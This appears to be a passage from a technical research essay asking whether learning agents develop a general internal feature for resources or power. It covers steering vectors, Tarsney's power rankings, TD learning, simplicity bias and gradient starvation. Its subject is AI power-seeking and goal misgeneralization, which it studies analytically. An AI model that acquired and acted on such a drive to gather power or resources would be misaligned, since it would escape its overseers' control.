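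The theorem allows for small errors. If you flip a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, note which side came up more often, and do the same with another 1,000 flips, the two results usually agree, except when the bias is close to one half. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that knowing the second batch leaves on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result. The theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

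Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a system in which one component persists while everything else gets scrambled. A long strategy game is much like that, because a player can move any unit and rebuild any building, so what the player can do an hour from now depends mainly on the stock of resources. An untouched bank balance also persists, and you can read it today or next month. A learner that has to predict the distant future would therefore benefit from representing such resources. The case is weaker if the learner sees only what people buy, because a millionaire's purchase of milk looks like anyone else's.

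The number of exits from a room is a less clear case. You can't tell from one doorway how many others there are, so the number isn't redundant across the parts of the room. It is redundant over time, because you could count the exits on different days, but so are the windows and the colour of the walls. The natural latent here is everything about the room that stays the same. The number of exits can be computed from that information, but the theorem gives no reason to think that a network has computed it. What counts as an exit also depends on the purpose. A door to a walled courtyard is an exit for someone who wants a cigarette but not for a fire inspector. As *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (2021) argues, how good an abstraction is depends on the questions one uses it to answer.

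Some forms of social influence are close to natural latents and others are not. An army officer's rank is close to one, because you can infer it from how any one soldier behaves, and once you know it, one soldier's behaviour tells you little more about the next soldier's. But someone in an office may get things done because one colleague owes them a favour, another likes them and a third is afraid of them. You can't infer this person's overall influence from any one of these relationships, so the criterion gives no reason to expect a single internal quantity for it.

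A bigger gap remains between natural latents and premise 2. Keys in a maze and money in a shop may each meet the criterion, but the number of keys in one game carries no information about the balance in another. Keys and money share a role, which is to let the agent do things later. A network would have to learn that role, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

That doesn't refute the broader hypothesis. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of Wentworth's research, separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from the particular mathematics used to describe them. Many systems could learn a similar abstraction of "resource" even if the mathematics doesn't cover it, which is a reason to look at what real networks have learned.

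### Do networks converge on the same representations?

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. Their evidence was that measures of similarity between vision and language models rose with capability.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that much of this rise came from how similarity was measured. Wider networks score as more similar even when their contents are unrelated. Deeper networks also tend to score higher, because they have more layers to compare and researchers usually report the best match. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the image-text pairs so that each image went with the wrong text, and counted only similarity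 beyond what the shuffled data produced.

They applied the correction to 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, using 1,024 images and their accompanying texts. Before the correction, a standard measure of overall similarity had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the upward trend had gone. A local measure, which counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, kept a correlation near 0.85. As language models became more capable, the same items were increasingly close together in both models, but the distances between items did not become more similar.

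Junwon You, Mihyun Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, think this understates the agreement. They point out that the local measure ignores distances while the global ones use them. For a fair comparison, they join all the items in each model into one tree, using the shortest links that connect them all, and check which links the two trees share. By this measure, more capable models agree more about the overall structure too. The agreement weakens at both scales when the links' lengths must also match.

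Premise 2 could hold with only the weaker kind of agreement, because a value estimate doesn't need another network's scale. If a network places an empty purse next to a thin one and a thin one next to a full one, the estimate could use that ordering. But these tests compare images, video and text, and a picture can have many neighbours for reasons unrelated to what anyone could do in the scene. Options and control concern the effects of actions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) addresses the question for networks that predict those effects, and describes the area as largely unexplored.

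The convergence may also come from the data, since people chose what to photograph and wrote the text. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) argues that language models imitate people's compressed mental picture of the world rather than the world itself. If so, language models may share a concept of wealth because people have one. An agent that has only played maze games doesn't have that source.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues, against the Platonic hypothesis, that even a perfect match between two networks wouldn't establish what they represent. For example, two maze agents might share an internal signal that rises as they collect keys. If keys accumulate over the course of a level, the signal could equally represent elapsed time.

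### Directions for power in language models

The most direct evidence about power comes from steering vectors. A researcher collects pairs of answers, one that shows a trait and one that doesn't, and records the network's internal activations for each. The average difference is a direction in the space of activations:

$$v = \text{mean}(h_{\text{with trait}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{without trait}})$$

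Adding a multiple of $v$ while the model writes often makes it show more of the trait. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) computes such directions for the ten values in Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values, one of which is power. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) steers models towards or away from power-seeking and has another model rate the answers from 0 to 10 for willingness to acquire, keep or expand power, authority or influence.

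Newer work often treats power and resources as separate traits. *SYNC* (2026), a method for controlling a model's persona, scores the desire for power and the desire for wealth separately. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) uses a refined list of Schwartz's values that divides power into control over people and control of material and social resources. These are human categories, so they don't show how a network separates these concepts, but a model that learned from human text may well have picked up the same division.

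A single trait can also have more than one direction. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, extracted directions using seven kinds of prompt. The directions often differed, but none clearly worked better than the rest. All had the intended effect on average but often had the opposite effect on individual questions. Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), covers 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality. It concludes that steering is unreliable where a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. Steering works better where the activations for the two kinds of answer are well separated, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) finds the same across several model families.

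A "power direction" may include features common to all statements of values, as well as features specific to power. *Steering Geometry* (2026) extracts directions for 20 values and subtracts their average before comparing them. Without that step, the common features would make the directions look more alike than they are.

More importantly, most of these directions concern an attitude, separating answers that welcome power from answers that decline it. Premise 2 instead concerns whether the network represents how much the agent has. A model could have a clear direction for ambition without any internal record of its remaining budget.

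A researcher could look for such a record with a linear probe, which others have used to find human concepts in chess networks. A probe is a weighted sum of the network's activations, $w \cdot h + b$, with weights chosen to predict some label, such as the number of keys the agent holds. If the probe predicts well on new examples, the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to read out. The test must use new examples because a probe with 4,000 activations can usually fit any labels on 1,000 examples, even random ones.

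A probe can succeed even when the network has no shared feature for resources. For example, a network might have one unit that counts keys in the maze game and another that counts coins in a shop game, with each unit at zero outside its own game. A probe trained on both games to predict "resources" would add the two units and be right every time, even though the network itself never combines them. A better test is to train the probe on the maze alone and try it in the shop. In this example, it would predict zero coins in every shop.

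A probe also does not show that the network uses what the probe finds. *BACH-V* (2026) used probes in Qwen3-8B, a language model, that reliably picked out text about particular human values. Pushing the activations along the same directions changed the model's judgements in tests of concrete cases, but had no significant effect when both the probe and the test used abstract descriptions. So the strongest evidence for premise 2 would be an intervention across tasks. A researcher would find a direction that tracks keys in the maze, increase the activations along it while the agent is in the shop, and see whether the agent's value estimate rises.

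### Is there a single quantity to learn?

Tarsney shows that situations often can't be ranked by power unless we know something about the agent's goals. The search for a general power feature assumes that they can be ranked. Tarsney describes a situation by the set of probability distributions over outcomes that the agent could bring about from it. If one situation's set contains all of another's and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the situation with the larger set. If the larger set extends the smaller in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Extra money, energy or computing power may extend the set in this way, although Tarsney grants that this is an idealisation. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others.

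Tarsney's proof amounts to this example. A hat holds ten slips, each naming a different outcome, and someone will draw one at random. Before the draw, the agent may either remove a slip or add two more copies of one. An agent that is easy to please rates nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0, while an agent that is hard to please rates one outcome at 1 and nine at 0. The table gives the average result for each, along with two other cases for comparison.

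| What the agent can do | Easy to please | Hard to please |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Remove one slip | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Add two copies of one slip | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| Choose the slip | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first agent should remove a slip and the second should add copies, so neither ability is more powerful for both agents. Tarsney proves that every complete ranking of situations has some pair where an agent with random goals, drawn in some permissible way, is more likely to choose the lower-ranked situation. If there is no single ordering, there may be no single feature for different networks to learn.

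But a network in training faces a particular mix of tasks, not every possible goal, and that mix can determine which option is better on average. If a share $p$ of the tasks resemble the first column and the rest the second, removing a slip is better on average when $p$ is above 5/8, and adding copies is better when it is below. Similarly, how Turner and colleagues' POWER ranks situations depends on the chosen range of reward functions. So a network could learn an ordering for its own training tasks, and a network trained on a different mix could learn another. That makes it less likely that different learners would converge on the same feature.

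The other reply is that a rough ranking may be enough. Both agents in the table do at least as well when they can choose the slip as in any other case, and both do worst when they can do nothing. Tarsney makes the same point about absolute power, which is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximises expected utility would do no better in any other situation, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney expects the ranking to predict much less in a world of many competing parties, where nobody can get close to absolute power and trying is risky.

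Training tasks probably resemble that world at the top of the scale, since few of them offer anything like absolute power. But at the bottom of the scale, agents often run out of battery, lives or money, and an agent that can no longer act will fail at most tasks. The most plausible general feature is therefore a coarse one that separates being stuck from being able to act. It could lead an agent to avoid running out of keys in an unfamiliar game, but it wouldn't make having twenty keys look better than having nineteen.

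## When does a value estimate put its weight on a shared feature?

Suppose a network has an internal quantity that rises whenever the agent holds a resource. Premise 3 is that the value estimate puts weight on this quantity rather than on separate entries for keys in one maze and coins in one shop. Both ways of storing the value can fit the training data perfectly, in which case their estimates differ only in contexts the agent has never encountered.

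A linear estimate small enough to solve by hand shows when a value estimate puts its weight on a shared feature. This example illustrates a mechanism and is not evidence about what large networks learn.

### One shared weight and many local ones

Let the estimate for holding the resource in context $i$ be

$$\hat V_i = s + c_i.$$

The shared weight $s$ counts in every context, and the local weight $c_i$ counts only in context $i$. There are $N$ training contexts, and in each of them the resource is worth 1, so a perfect fit needs $s + c_i = 1$ for every $i$. That is $N$ equations for $N+1$ weights, so many solutions fit. With four contexts, they include these:

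| Solution | Shared weight | Each local weight | Sum of squared weights | Value in a new context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All local | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| All shared | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Smallest weights | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The local weight for a new context is still at its starting value of zero, so the estimate there is simply $s$.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to the error times the size of the weight's feature. When the agent holds the resource in context $i$, both features equal 1, so $s$ and $c_i$ change by the same amount. The shared weight receives the updates from every context, while each local weight receives only those from its own. If all weights start at zero, $s$ therefore always equals the sum of the local weights. Once the fit is perfect, each local weight is $1 - s$, which gives

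$$s = N(1-s), \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{N}{N+1}.$$

The shared weight is 0.5 after training in one context, 0.8 after four and 0.9 after nine.

Minimising the sum of the squared weights gives the same answer. Substituting $c_i = 1 - s$ makes this sum $s^2 + N(1-s)^2$. Its derivative is zero when $2s = 2N(1-s)$, which is the equation above.

The two methods agree because, in a linear model with more weights than data points, gradient descent on squared error finds the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights). *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) sets out this general result, and Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues explain it in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017). Every gradient is a combination of the training examples' feature vectors, so weights that start at zero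 always remain such a combination. Only one perfect fit has this form, and it has the smallest norm.

In the example, raising $s$ and lowering every $c_i$ by the same amount changes no training estimate. The three solutions in the table differ along this direction. The gradient of the training error has no component in this direction, so gradient descent never moves the weights along it.

### Contexts where the resource is useless

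Now add $K$ training contexts where the resource is worth 0. A perfect fit there needs a local weight of $-s$ to cancel the shared one. The shared weight still equals the sum of all the local weights, so

$$s = N(1-s) - Ks, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{N}{N+K+1}.$$

With four useful contexts and four useless ones, $s$ is 0.44. With many contexts, $s$ approaches the fraction in which the resource was useful. That fraction is a sensible guess for a context the agent knows nothing about, but a mistake if the agent can see that the resource is useless there. Good performance in training wouldn't reveal the problem, because every estimate in the $K$ useless contexts is exactly right.

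However, the fit is right only at the end of training. If every update uses all eight contexts, the shared weight approaches its final value nine times as fast as the local weights make their corrections. So for a while the estimate is close to 0.44 everywhere, including in the training contexts where the resource is useless. How often a context comes up affects how quickly the weights fit it but not the final result, so a rare useless context counts fully towards $K$ only if training lasts long enough.

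The starting weights also matter. *Deep learning* (2021), a survey of the statistical theory, explains that when gradient descent starts from weights other than zero on this kind of problem, it finds the perfect fit closest to them. Suppose the agent has trained in four useful contexts, so $s$ is 0.8, and then trains only in a new context where the resource is useless. The shared weight and the new local weight fall by equal amounts until they cancel, at 0.4 and −0.4. The estimate in a second useless context then starts at 0.4, and training there lowers $s$ to 0.2.

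This quick correction makes the estimate less accurate in the four old contexts, where it drops from 1 to 0.6 after the first useless context. If the agent keeps training in the old contexts too, the shared weight falls only to 0.67 after one useless context and 0.57 after two. How fast a trained agent loses interest in useless keys therefore depends on whether it still practises in mazes where keys are useful.

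### A feature for usability

So far, the estimate could distinguish a usable resource from a useless one only by the context. We now add a feature, with weight $u$, that equals 1 when the agent holds a resource it can use. The weights must then satisfy $s + u + c = 1$ in each useful context and $s + d = 0$ in each useless one, where $c$ and $d$ are the respective local weights.

Gradient descent from zero again fixes the rest. The weight $u$ receives every update from the useful contexts, so $u = Nc$. The shared weight receives every update from both kinds, so $s = Nc + Kd$. Putting $d = -s$ into the last equation gives $s = Nc/(K+1)$, and the perfect fit then gives

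$$s = \frac{N}{(N+1)(K+1)+N}, \qquad u = (K+1)\,s.$$

In a new context, the estimate for a useless resource is $s$ and the estimate for a usable one is $s+u$. With four useful training contexts, the results are:

| Is there a usability feature? | Useless contexts in training | Useless resource, new context | Usable resource, new context |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| No | 4 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
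| Yes | 0 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Yes | 4 | 0.14 | 0.83 |

A useless resource gets about a sixth of a usable one's estimated value when the network represents usability and usability varied in training. When only one of these conditions holds, it gets at least about half.

Adding more contexts where the resource is useful makes the problem worse. With no useless contexts ($K = 0$), the estimated value of a useless resource rises towards 0.5 as the number of useful contexts, $N$, grows, even though the estimate has a usability feature. With four useless contexts, it never exceeds 1/6. Keys were always scarce in the training mazes of Langosco and colleagues, which corresponds to $K = 0$, so more mazes of the same kind would not have helped.

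In a useless-means test, an agent acting on the first row's estimates would give up nearly 0.80 in reward for a useless resource, while one acting on the last row's estimates would give up at most 0.14.

### Correlated features and feature size

When $K$ is zero, the usability feature is present in training exactly when the resource is. Gradient descent can't tell the two features apart, so it gives them equal weight. The same happens with any other feature that always accompanies the resource, such as a lit icon or a particular sound. If there are $m$ such features in all, including the resource itself, each gets a weight of

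$$\frac{N}{mN+1}.$$

With four contexts and five features, each weight is 0.19. In a new context, a useless resource has an estimated value of only 0.19 if it appears without the other four features, but 0.95 if it appears with all of them. This gives some support to Kokotajlo's objection that resources are only one of many possible stand-ins for reward. It also means that an experiment that changes the other features along with the resource's usefulness may underestimate how much value all five have acquired together.

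A feature that usually, but not always, accompanies reward can still attract weight. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) studies classifiers that could sort every example correctly by a reliable feature alone. They still use an unreliable feature, because it handles most of the examples with little weight. Only a minority must then be handled separately, so the total weight needed is smaller than with the reliable feature alone. "Holds the resource" can be a shortcut of this kind, with the local weights handling the exceptions.

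The size of a feature matters too. If the shared feature takes the value $a$ where the local ones take the value 1, its contribution to the estimate in a new context is

$$\frac{a^2N}{a^2N+1}.$$

The square appears because a larger feature produces larger updates to its weight and then multiplies that weight in the estimate. With four contexts, doubling the size of the shared feature raises its contribution from 0.80 to 0.94, the same as having sixteen contexts with the feature at its original size.

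A network can therefore represent usability more or less strongly. With four useful and four useless contexts, a usability feature a quarter as large as the others reduces the value of a useless resource only from 0.44 to 0.39. At half size it reduces the value to 0.29, and at double size to 0.04. A probe might read usability perfectly from a network's activations even though the signal is too weak to influence the value estimate much.

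### What temporal-difference learning changes

The example so far has assumed that training supplies the correct value of each situation, whereas temporal-difference (TD) learning builds its targets partly from the agent's own estimates. It settles at a fixed point, where the average update to every weight is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R + \gamma \hat V(s') - \hat V(s))\,x(s)\big] = 0.$$

Here $x(s)$ is the list of features of situation $s$.

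Suppose the agent holds a key for two steps and gets a reward of 1 at the end of the second. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the correct values are 0.9 and 1. If both steps have the same features, though, they must share one estimate, $v$. The error is $0.9v - v$ on the first step and $1 - v$ on the second, and the two cancel when $v = 1/1.1$, or about 0.91. The single estimate with the smallest squared error from the correct values is 0.95.

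Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that a linear estimate converges to this fixed point, which is unique, if the features are linearly independent, the agent learns from situations as often as its own behaviour visits them, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. If the features can express the correct values, the estimate converges to those values. Otherwise, for the one-step version of TD described here, the error at the fixed point is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the smallest error the features allow, which is a factor of 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$.

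The shared and local features are linearly dependent, because "holds the resource" is the sum of "holds the resource in context $i$" over all training contexts. *Almost Sure Convergence of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features* (2024) proves that TD still converges to a set of fixed points in this case. There can be infinitely many of them, but they all give the same estimates for the situations in the process the agent learns from. A new context lies outside that process, so the theorem does not determine the estimate there.

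The starting weights determine how the estimate is divided between the shared and local features. Each TD update still changes $s$ and $c_i$ by the same amount, whatever the target, so if all the weights start at zero, the shared weight still equals the sum of the local ones. In four contexts like the two-step one above, the shared weight again supplies four fifths of the estimate, or 0.73 out of 0.91. Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Leveraging Overparameterization in Recursive Value Estimation*, prove the general version for linear estimates with more weights than training situations. If TD starts from zero and converges, it finds the smallest weights that make the estimates consistent with one another and that combine only the features of situations it has updated. Bordelon, Masset and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*,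 find that with more features than states, and enough data on every state, the estimates for those states are exactly right.

TD does add one way for a mistake to spread. Suppose an agent learns offline from a fixed set of recorded steps. One recording ends as the agent steps from a corridor into a new room, where it holds a useless resource, so training never updates the estimate for the room. With a shared weight of 0.8, the room's estimate is 0.8, and the corridor gets an estimate of 0.72. An agent that gathered its own experience would enter the room, get nothing and correct both estimates.

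Another method, residual minimization, uses the same data but changes the estimates at both ends of a step to make them agree. In the corridor example, it gives the room a value of 0.41 and the corridor a value of 0.37. Xiao and colleagues show that the two methods can settle on different weights even when both fit every recorded step.

All of this assumes that learning converges, which it may not. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy give examples in which TD estimates grow without limit because the mix of situations the agent learns from differs from the mix its own behaviour would produce. Q-learning can face this problem because it often learns from old or exploratory behaviour. A common remedy is a target network, an occasionally updated copy of the estimate that supplies the learning targets. *Target Networks and Over-parameterization Stabilize Off-policy Bootstrapping with Function Approximation*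 (Che, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proves that combining a target network with surplus features makes convergence easier to guarantee in certain cases, though neither measure gives that guarantee alone.

### Adam and other ways of updating weights

Many networks are trained with Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been. In the example without useless contexts, the shared weight gets gradients $N$ times as large as each local weight's, and Adam cancels this advantage.

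A lemma from Wilson and colleagues gives the exact weights when every update uses all the contexts. Adam and two related methods make all the weights equal, so the shared weight is 0.5 whether there is one context or a hundred. If we add the usability feature, all three kinds of weight are 1/3, and a useless resource in a new context gets an estimated value of 1/3. The lemma's condition fails once some contexts have a value of zero, so the lemma doesn't cover other values of $K$.

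We would expect this behaviour from a method that depends mainly on the sign of each gradient. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) explains that Adam without its running averages uses only the sign. According to *How Far is Adam from Natural Gradient Descent?* (2026), Adam with running averages still seems to behave more like a sign-based method in neural networks than like natural gradient descent, with which it has often been compared. The number of useful contexts may therefore matter less in practice than $N/(N+1)$ suggests.

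But Adam doesn't reliably keep weight off the wrong features. Wilson and colleagues built a classification problem in which one feature gives the right answer, two are always present and the rest each appear in a single example. The adaptive method they analyse gives the two uninformative features as much weight as the correct one. If most training examples are positive, it labels every new example positive, while gradient descent labels them all correctly.

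### Networks that learn their own features

A neural network has to learn features such as "holds the resource" and "can use the resource". *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) has the closest theory to the linear example. It studies kernel models, which have fixed features and learn only the weights on them, as a simplified account of networks whose features change little in training.

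In one of their tasks, each input is a pair of symbols with hidden values from −4 to 4, and the model has to give the sum. Training includes every pair that contains at least one of $p$ chosen symbols. On all other pairs, the model's answer is the correct sum multiplied by

$$m = \frac{p\,S_1}{p\,S_1 + S_2},$$

where $S_1$ measures how strongly the model represents each single symbol and $S_2$ how strongly it represents the particular pair. The formula has the same form as the one for feature size, with single symbols as the shared features and pairs as the local ones. If $S_1$ is 0.4 and $S_2$ is 0.2, the model gives 67% of the correct sum when $p$ is 1, and 89% when $p$ is 4. Lippl and Stachenfeld call the shortfall a memorization leak, because the model has stored part of each answer under the individual pair.

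They then trained three kinds of image network on picture versions of the task. On new pairs, the networks' answers were again too small by a roughly constant factor, and larger training sets generally brought them closer to the correct sums. The exact sizes didn't match the formula. In the networks they checked, the internal representation had changed substantially during training, which the theory doesn't allow for.

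Premise 3 may fail in very deep networks. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that when such networks have random weights and a standard activation function, the representation of the full combination dominates all others. Such a network would act as a lookup table and assign no value to a resource in a new context.

Their theory also shows that, in a new situation, a kernel model can only add up values for single components and combinations that appeared in training, so a usability feature has to be made of these. For example, the combination of a key and an opened chest can carry a negative value that cancels the value of the key, but only if the two appeared together in training. And if usability is indicated differently in each game, such as by an opened chest in one and a closed shop in another, a kernel model can't learn that the indicators mean the same thing and apply the lesson to a new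 pairing. Networks that change their features may do better, since they succeeded where kernel models failed on the related problem of inferring that A matches C because A matches B and B matches C.

Lippl and Stachenfeld also tested the kind of rule that usability requires, where a cue determines which of two other features matters. When they left many combinations out of training, the cue alone predicted the right answer in 2/3 of cases. The networks relied on it and did worse than chance on the missing combinations. When fewer combinations were missing, the cue predicted 9/16 of the answers, and the networks did better than chance on the missing combinations. So including a few useless resources in training may not be enough if their uselessness always coincides with something simpler, such as being in one particular room.

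*On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that TD can create such features in two-layer networks when future reward depends on products of the raw inputs, such as "key in hand" times "chest still shut". A TD update changes the hidden layer so that it captures the relevant products better. Updating both layers makes the expected response to these products $2(d+1)$ times as large as updating only the output weights, where $d$ is the number of inputs, so the factor is 22 with ten inputs. Estimates for later steps can help train those for earlier steps even while the later estimates are still inaccurate.

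The proof applies to environments built for the purpose, where the agent acts at random during learning. It also requires the products to affect the training targets. If every chest in training is still shut when the agent has a key, "usable key" and "key" never differ, so training does not push the network to compute the product.

*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to doubt that a value estimate learned by TD will rely on shared features at all. It first analyses estimates stored in a table. An error that is the same in every situation shrinks at a rate of $1-\gamma$, while one that flips sign at every step can shrink at a rate of up to $1+\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the flipping error can shrink at up to 19 times the rate of the constant one. An agent usually holds a resource for many steps, so the resource's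 contribution to value is closer to the constant kind, which TD learns late.

Lyle and colleagues then measured how much an update in one situation changed a network's output in others. In tasks with frequent rewards, networks trained by TD generalised less between situations than untrained networks did, and their updates resembled a lookup table's. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) also finds that TD generalises worse than supervised learning with the same data and final targets. In terms of the linear example, TD seems to favour the local weights.

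Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a different change, which could have the opposite effect. As value networks trained on their own estimates, their learned features spanned fewer independent directions. A network with fewer directions can make fewer distinctions, and it might lose the one between usable and useless resources, though Kumar and colleagues didn't test this.

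None of these experiments varied the usefulness of a resource across contexts, and whether training on many tasks favours one simple feature is also an empirical question. In Lyle and colleagues' comparison, networks trained by policy gradients, which adjust the choice of actions directly, showed a large effect on behaviour in other situations after an update in one. A general tendency to collect resources could therefore develop in an agent's actor even if its critic stores values context by context. An experimenter who examined only the value estimates would miss that tendency.

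## Does training on many tasks favour one simple feature that predicts success?

In the linear example, the shared weight for a resource had an advantage over the local weights because every context updated it. But a real network also has to build its features, and some features are easier to build than others.

### Simplicity bias

Neural networks tend to fit their training data with the simplest features that work, which researchers call simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues measured how strong this bias can be in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) by constructing data in which several features each gave the right answer. They counted a feature as simple if separating its two classes takes few straight cuts. A linear feature takes one, while a feature whose classes alternate in five bands takes four.

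Researchers trained networks on one linear feature and many banded ones, then scrambled one kind at a time in the test data. Scrambling the linear feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Scrambling all the banded features made no difference, even when there were 249 of them. The networks could learn the banded features, since they reached 100% accuracy without the linear one. In another test, the linear feature predicted the correct label only 95% of the time, while the banded ones always did. The networks still relied on the linear feature and got about 95% of new examples right.

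Later work suggests that the bias is not always so extreme. Shah and colleagues had also trained networks on pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photo of a vehicle, with zeros always next to cars and ones always next to trucks. The networks' answers depended only on the digit. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) used the same pictures, examined the top-ranked components of trained networks, and found that the networks do respond to the vehicles. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) found that networks applied a simple feature only to the subgroups of examples that had contained it in training, much like a decision tree with several levels. Such a network might value keys only in environments that look like mazes.

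Simplicity bias supports premise 3 mainly where premise 2 already holds, for instance in a model that has learned a concept of resources from text. If a network already has an internal quantity that rises with any resource, the rule "resources are good" needs only one threshold on that quantity, which is simpler than twenty separate rules for twenty games. For a network that starts from pixels, the picture of a yellow key is a much simpler feature than "resource", so the bias would favour the picture. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, raises the possibility that the real bias is towards whatever patterns occur most often in the data. That would help a feature shared by many tasks, but only if the network can detect it.

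The amount of data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. A rule $p$ costs the bits needed to describe it, plus the bits needed to correct its errors on $N$ training examples:

$$L(p) + N\,D(p)$$

Here $L(p)$ is the length of the description and $D(p)$ is the average correction per example. Suppose the rule "resources are good" takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.05 bits of correction per example, because resources are useless in a few tasks. A rule that spells out where they are useful takes 600 bits and needs no correction. The longer rule takes 500 more bits to describe but saves 0.05 bits per example, so after 10,000 examples it needs fewer bits in total, counting both description and corrections. If resources were useful in every training task, the short rule would make no errors, and its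 total would stay lower however many examples there were.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on networks that had to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. In one version, the digit's colour was an easier but less reliable clue than its shape. In another, a watermark was more reliable than the shape, but a network could use it only by memorising many patterns. Across all the settings they tried, the amount of data at which networks switched clues correlated at 0.976 with the amount the theory predicted. In the watermark version, networks relied on the shape most at intermediate amounts of data, then moved to the watermarks with more data. More data can therefore replace a general rule with one tied to the training contexts, whereas the argument about resources depends on the opposite.

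With more varied training, an agent abandons a crude rule sooner because the rule leads to more errors. This fits with the CoinRun experiments of Langosco and colleagues, whose agents ignored the coin less often when it had sometimes been placed at random during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training on levels that distinguish the real goal from a stand-in. It doesn't assume that anyone knows in advance which levels do this, but it does assume that such levels are available for training and that their rewards are correct. For resources, the level generator must at least be able to produce levels with more keys than the agent needs.

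### Gradient starvation

A feature that a network learns early can also prevent it from learning others. Training changes a network in response to its errors, so once the network gets an example right using one feature, that example contributes little to learning any other. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018).

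In their simplest case, one feature appears in every example of a class, a second appears in a fraction $\lambda$ of them, and neither appears in the other class. Both are perfect evidence of the class. Training stops when the network recognises the first feature alone with confidence $1-\delta$. Under some assumptions about the starting weights, they prove that its confidence in an example with only the second feature is then at most

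$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda \log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}}.$$

If the network is 99.99% confident about the first feature and the second appears in a tenth of the examples, this limit is 72%. If the second appears in one example in a hundred, the limit is 52%, barely better than chance. They also trained a network to tell cats from dogs after brightening all the dog pictures and darkening all the cat pictures. It got every altered test picture right but only 43.2% of the original ones.

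For example, one feature might be that the agent holds a resource of any kind, and another might be that it holds a key next to a shut chest. The second feature is present in only a small share of the rewarded situations, so the first would get most of the credit, and the agent would learn little about what makes a key worth having.

The theorem covers classifiers trained with cross-entropy loss. So does the more general theorem in *Gradient Starvation* (2020), which proves that, for two features in a very wide network, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. Value estimates are more often trained to minimise squared error, which produces different dynamics, but a linear estimate trained this way shows an even more extreme effect in the same example. Suppose the correct value is 1 whenever the agent holds a resource. Some examples contain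 only the first feature, so its weight must be 1. Others contain both, so the two weights must add up to 1, and the second weight, for the key next to the chest, must be 0. The key can gain weight only if training also includes resources that turn out to be worth less than 1.

However, gradient starvation favours the feature that a network learns first, which may not be the general one. *Gradient Starvation* gives the example of a chess book that marks the best move in every position with a red arrow. A network that learns to follow the arrows stops making errors, so it has no errors left from which to learn chess. In a maze game, the yellow picture of a key could have the same effect. If the agent learns early that yellow key-shaped things are good, training does less to teach it a concept of resources that would also cover coins.

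Starvation also depends on how one trains the network. *Gradient Starvation* proposes a penalty on large outputs, which keeps the network from becoming so confident that its errors vanish. In one experiment, the colour of a digit usually indicated the right answer in training and the wrong one in testing. Ordinary training gave 23.7% test accuracy, and the penalty raised it to 68.4%. The penalised network had learned to use the digit's shape as well as its colour.

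### Separate outputs and task labels

An agent trained on many tasks can often tell which task it is doing, and this makes specific rules much shorter. In the compression example, the longer rule took 500 extra bits, perhaps mostly to recognise the task from the picture. If a label names the task, a rule for twenty tasks needs at best twenty extra bits, one for whether resources are useful in each. If the rule saves 0.05 bits per example, it makes up for those extra bits after 400 examples instead of 10,000. Real networks don't store rules this efficiently, but a label still removes one of the main reasons to treat all tasks alike.

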